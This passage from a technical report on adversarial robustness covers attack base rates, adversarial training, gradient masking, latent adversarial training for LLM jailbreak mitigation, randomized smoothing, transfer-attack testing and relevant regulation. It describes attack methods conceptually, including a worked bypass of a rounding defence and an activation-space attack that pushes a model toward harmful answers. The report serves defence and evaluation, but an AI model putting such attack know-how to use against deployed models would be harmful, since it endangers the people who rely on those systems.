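With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, it may lose at most 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models now, but they note that an error an attacker causes may cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs $k$ times as much, the same reasoning gives

$$z < \frac{kpA}{1 - p + kp}$$

With $k = 100$, the robust model would be worth having even if it lost up to 48 percentage points. Neither result includes the cost of training it. The conclusion depends on how often attacks happen and how much they cost, and a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence about either.

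Suppose a database held 1,000 representative incidents and none involved an adversarial example. If investigators always recognised such attacks, you could be 95% confident that they caused less than about 0.3% of incidents. If investigators recognised only one attack in 20, that upper limit would rise to about 6%. They might well miss most attacks, because the victim sees only a wrong answer, and models also give wrong answers when nobody is attacking them. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they weren't equipped to protect their models. Many of those organisations would probably struggle to investigate an attack too.

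How strongly a lack of reported attacks suggests that they are rare also depends on the kind of attack. Stickers on a stop sign are still there after a crash for investigators to photograph, so a lack of such cases is moderately reassuring. An altered scan in an insurance claim shows no visible sign of the change, and the person who altered it has good reason to hide it, so a lack of reports of this kind of fraud is almost no evidence either way.

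Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Watching attackers directly is one way to get better evidence. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, the security research group Zenity Labs describes setting up decoy AI agents to record what real attackers try. Decoys can reveal attempts that an ordinary victim would never notice, but not a doctor altering scans in their own clinic.

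## What defences, tests and rules can assure before high-stakes use

A hospital or carmaker can't treat a lack of reported attacks as evidence of safety, so any assurance has to come from how developers train and test the model. Most available methods deal with changes to the input, and few cover changes to generative factors or hidden activations.

### Training on the worst inputs

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on the examples it receives. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbed version of each example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the goal as

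$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\ y_i)$$

In the inner part, the trainer attacks the model with its current weights $\theta$, running projected gradient descent on each batch of images to find a damaging $\delta$ within the budget. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct label $y_i$ despite $\delta$. Each batch needs a new attack, which can make training 3 to 30 times as long.

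The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the resulting models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the leaderboard's entries with ordinary models. The table's last column shows how much ordinary accuracy the entries lose on average compared with an ordinary model of exactly the same design.

| Images and budget | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same design |
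|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

An attacker can still make the model in the first row misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. Without any attack, this model makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary model. That ratio overstates how much adversarial training increases errors, because the two models also differ in design.

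The newest entry in Bunzel's comparison is from 2024, and progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) had already reached 73.7% in the setting shown in the first row.

On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues reported 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% ordinary accuracy, well above the leaderboard's best. They ran AutoAttack themselves on 5,000 images. They trained first on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. This saved enough computation to let them train a model with a billion parameters on more than five billion samples, using about 12 times the computation of the previous record. Larger models and datasets raised both kinds of accuracy, and they saw no sign of a limit.

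Whether a robust model is worth its loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Under the rule of Raff, Benaroch and Farris, losing 8.5 points from about 83% is worthwhile only if more than 10% of inputs are attacks, assuming that every error does equal harm. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The true thresholds are higher because the rule assumes that the robust model withstands every attack, which these models don't.

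Adversarial training mainly protects against the misuse of non-robust features, and only within the budget used in training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found that models trained against L-infinity changes did poorly against other kinds of attack. Scale seems to help. The billion-parameter model was trained only against L-infinity changes, but it still had 70.4% accuracy under L2 changes of length 2 and 46.7% under an attack that limits the sum of all changes to 75.

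Those limits still apply only to pixel changes. They do not cover changes to generative factors, and Dunn and colleagues even found that an adversarially trained network was easier to fool through an image's coarse features. They cover hidden activations only indirectly, where a permitted input change would alter them.

### Why a defence needs an attack designed against it

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack could lower it. Some defences score well only because they stop the usual attacks from working, which is called gradient masking.

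The two-input model from the start of the report computes $4x_1 - 3x_2$ and answers $+1$ for the input $(0.5,\ 0.6)$. If a developer adds a step that first rounds each input to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero, so projected gradient descent never moves and the model looks perfectly robust. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient. With a budget of 0.06, this attack changes the input to $(0.44,\ 0.66)$, which rounds to $(0.4,\ 0.7)$. The score falls to $-0.5$ and the answer flips. Without the rounding, the score would have fallen only to $-0.22$, so the defence makes this attack more damaging.

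Published evaluations have often overstated how well defences resist adversarial attacks. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. In the paper's 49 comparisons with published results, robust accuracy was lower than claimed in all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), researchers have eventually broken every empirical defence against adversarial attacks except those based on adversarial training.

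A good score under AutoAttack isn't enough to establish robustness either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, 2025) describes a partly random ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers, each with a small network added in front. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under the full AutoAttack, far above every model on the leaderboard, but 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

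Automated checks can catch some of these cases. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that looks for gradient masking before the main test. One of its checks compares attacks that use the model's weights with attacks that don't. If the attacks without the weights do better, the gradients are probably misleading. The tool also tests several norms, which makes it easier to spot a model that resists only one kind of change. A buyer should still ask who designed the attack, how much they knew about the defence and how long they tried.

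### Training against changes to hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the inner attack from the input to a hidden activation. Developers use it mainly to stop language models from complying with harmful requests. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives one version in detail. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the chosen point and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. Each training prompt $x$ has a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$, and the objective is

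$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6} \ L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\ y) - L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\ \tilde y)$$

The attack searches for a vector $\delta$ that makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely. Training then adjusts the weights to reverse this. In this version, the attack adds vectors at the token embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, and takes 16 steps each time. The procedure needs only 500 rounds of fine-tuning.

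*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that models represent high-level concepts more abstractly in their activations, so robustness at that level should last better than robustness to particular inputs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a variant that uses less compute and strikes a better balance between robustness and compute.

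This is the only safeguard here that directly covers activation perturbations, but it covers them only at the chosen layers and up to the chosen length. A length of 6 may be a large change in one model and a small one in another. If the early layers turn a small input change into an activation change of length 20, training against changes of length 6 may not help. The search can also find activations that no input produces, and training then uses part of the model's capacity to resist changes an outsider can't cause.

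Because the attack sets no limit on the input, the method might help against rephrased text or unusual scenes as well as faint pixel changes, but this needs a separate test. Success at preventing harmful answers is weak evidence about a tumour classifier, which has to give the correct diagnosis and can't simply refuse.

### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Randomized smoothing does provide one, at the price of many runs per input. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a vote:

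1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy.
2. Run $f$ on all the copies.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If someone perturbs the input by $\delta$, the noise is centred on a different point, but the two clouds of noise overlap heavily, so $p$ can't change much. The worst case is a flat boundary with $\delta$ pointing straight at it. The new probability is therefore at least

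$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative probability of a standard normal number. With two classes, the answer holds while this stays above one half, which gives a guaranteed radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. No perturbation with a smaller L2 norm can change the vote, whichever method or source model produced it. A perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the winning share from 99% to 91% at worst.

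A developer can only estimate $p$ from a finite number of runs, so the certificate uses a cautious lower limit. If 100 noisy copies all give the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.23, and with 100,000 it is 1.9. A larger $\sigma$ would also extend the radius, but only if the classifier still recognises the noisier images.

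In earlier experiments, training with random noise gave little protection. Smoothing differs because its guarantee applies to the vote over many noisy copies of the image, though not to a single run of the same network on the unaltered image.

A radius of 1.16 is also small, since changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by one 8-bit step exceeds it. Covering every change within the ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1. At $p = 0.99$, that requires noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

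The certificate covers any change to the input within its radius, including changes that exploit non-robust features, but a small rotation or a change in lighting usually moves the pixels much further than that. One could apply the same formula to a generator's latent vector or to a hidden activation by adding the noise there. But nobody knows the exact latent vector behind a real photograph, and a guarantee at a hidden layer doesn't limit how much the earlier layers amplify an input change. A certificate also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a smoothed classifier can give the same wrong answer about a scan throughout the radius.

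### Several models in place of one

A second model helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases, and the redundancy calculation showed that current language models' failures are far from independent. Developers can look for a second model that differs in ways the transfer experiments found to matter, such as pretraining, network design and training goal, since a different brand name is no evidence of such differences.

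To test a pair of models, a developer needs representative cases whose correct answers come from neither model. The developer should report how often both models fail, and how often they fail in the same way. If they never fail together in 3,000 such cases, the developer can be 95% confident that they do so less than 0.1% of the time. With 300 cases, that limit rises to 1%. A low rate on ordinary cases is weak evidence about attacks, so the developer also needs to test an attack designed to lower both models' performance at once. Designing an attack against one model and trying it on the other shows what happens if the attacker doesn't know about the second model.

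Medical classifiers with two possible answers are difficult for a rule that refers patients to a doctor when two models disagree. If a perturbation causes both models to err, they must give the same wrong answer, so the rule does not refer the patient.

Running two independently trained models can protect against errors caused by changes in all three kinds of latent feature, but to different degrees. It helps more with changes to hidden activations, because the models rarely respond alike to the same vector, than with changes to non-robust features, which they often share. For generative factors, such as an unusual pose, the protection depends on whether both models saw similar examples in training.

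### Estimating the risk from unknown source models

Developers rarely know which source model an attacker will use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible source and attack is infeasible. They propose choosing a few sources by their similarity to the target, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $M_p$ is the target and $S_i$ a candidate source, the two groups to choose from are

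$$M_1 = \{S_i : \text{CKA}(S_i, M_p) \geq r_1\} \qquad M_2 = \{S_i : \text{CKA}(S_i, M_p) \leq r_2\}$$

Cox and Bunzel suggest using some source models that are similar to the target, which should share many of its weaknesses, and some that are dissimilar, which should reveal others. They suggest similarity thresholds of about 0.55 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. They recommend more than two source models, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. They would then use a regression to estimate the risk from the results, but they don't specify the regression and report no experiments.

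Testing with varied sources is sensible, but CKA is a doubtful way to choose them. Gröger and colleagues found a size bias in the score, so a fixed threshold could select wide networks instead of similar ones. Murphy and Brostow found that even models with similar activations may be sensitive to different changes. A simpler approach, suggested by Mamede and colleagues' detectors, is to vary the design and pretraining of the sources directly. At least one source should be slightly robust, since attacks built on such models often transfer better.

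Reporting only the average success rate can also understate the risk. Suppose that attacks from five sources fool the target on 3%, 5%, 6%, 20% and 41% of images. The average is 15%, but an attacker with the last source succeeds on 41%, and one who can try all five succeeds on at least as many. Published rates are a poor substitute for such a test. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *RobustBlack* that researchers had mostly tried recent attacks of this kind on weak defences.

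These tests cover input perturbations that exploit features the models share. They would cover generative factors such as pose or lighting only if the attacks changed those too, and they don't cover changes made directly to the target model's activations.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through technical redundancy such as backup plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples.

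Article 15 doesn't specify a norm, budget or minimum robust accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. A developer could report 75% robust accuracy at one budget or 20% at another, and the article alone wouldn't determine whether either is appropriate. It also doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of latent feature, though its wording on errors could cover unusual poses and lighting, and its wording on attacks covers manipulated inputs.

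An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. As adopted in 2024, the Act covers AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. It leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

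The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. It groups attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the attack. It classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, separate from poisoned training data and attacks on privacy. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but it helps a developer say exactly which attacker a test represents.

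The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software also lists evasion, in which someone alters an input to cause a misclassification, among the security threats that makers should consider. It doesn't set a perturbation budget either.

### What a hospital or a carmaker could show

A hospital could run a scan classifier on its own past cases and report the error rate with a confidence interval. With the developer's help, it could also report accuracy under an attack designed for that classifier, with changes limited to a size suited to the scans. If the classifier uses smoothing, the hospital could report the share of scans whose predictions are both correct and certified within a stated L2 radius. None of this would show that the classifier is safe from an attacker who makes larger changes, or that its accuracy will hold when the hospital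 buys a new scanner.

Some protections don't depend on the model. If a medical scanner adds a digital signature to each file, the hospital can detect any later edit, however small. This would block much of the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe, as long as the signing key stays secret. The signature wouldn't reveal changes made before the file was signed, and it wouldn't prevent the model's ordinary errors.

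A carmaker can test generative factors much more thoroughly than pixels. An object's position and orientation take six numbers, so trying ten values for each gives a million rendered images, which a computer can check. By contrast, if each colour value in one small image can shift up or down by a fixed step, the number of possible combinations has more than 45,000 digits. The rendered images still leave gaps between the tested values, and the renderer may not reproduce effects such as glare or dirt on the lens.

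The carmaker would also have to test the whole system on the road, because a car's memory of past detections can change the result. If a particular sticker never hides a sign in 300 representative drives, the carmaker can be 95% confident that it does so less than 1% of the time under those conditions. That figure applies only to the sticker and software tested, so it doesn't cover a sticker designed later or the next software update.
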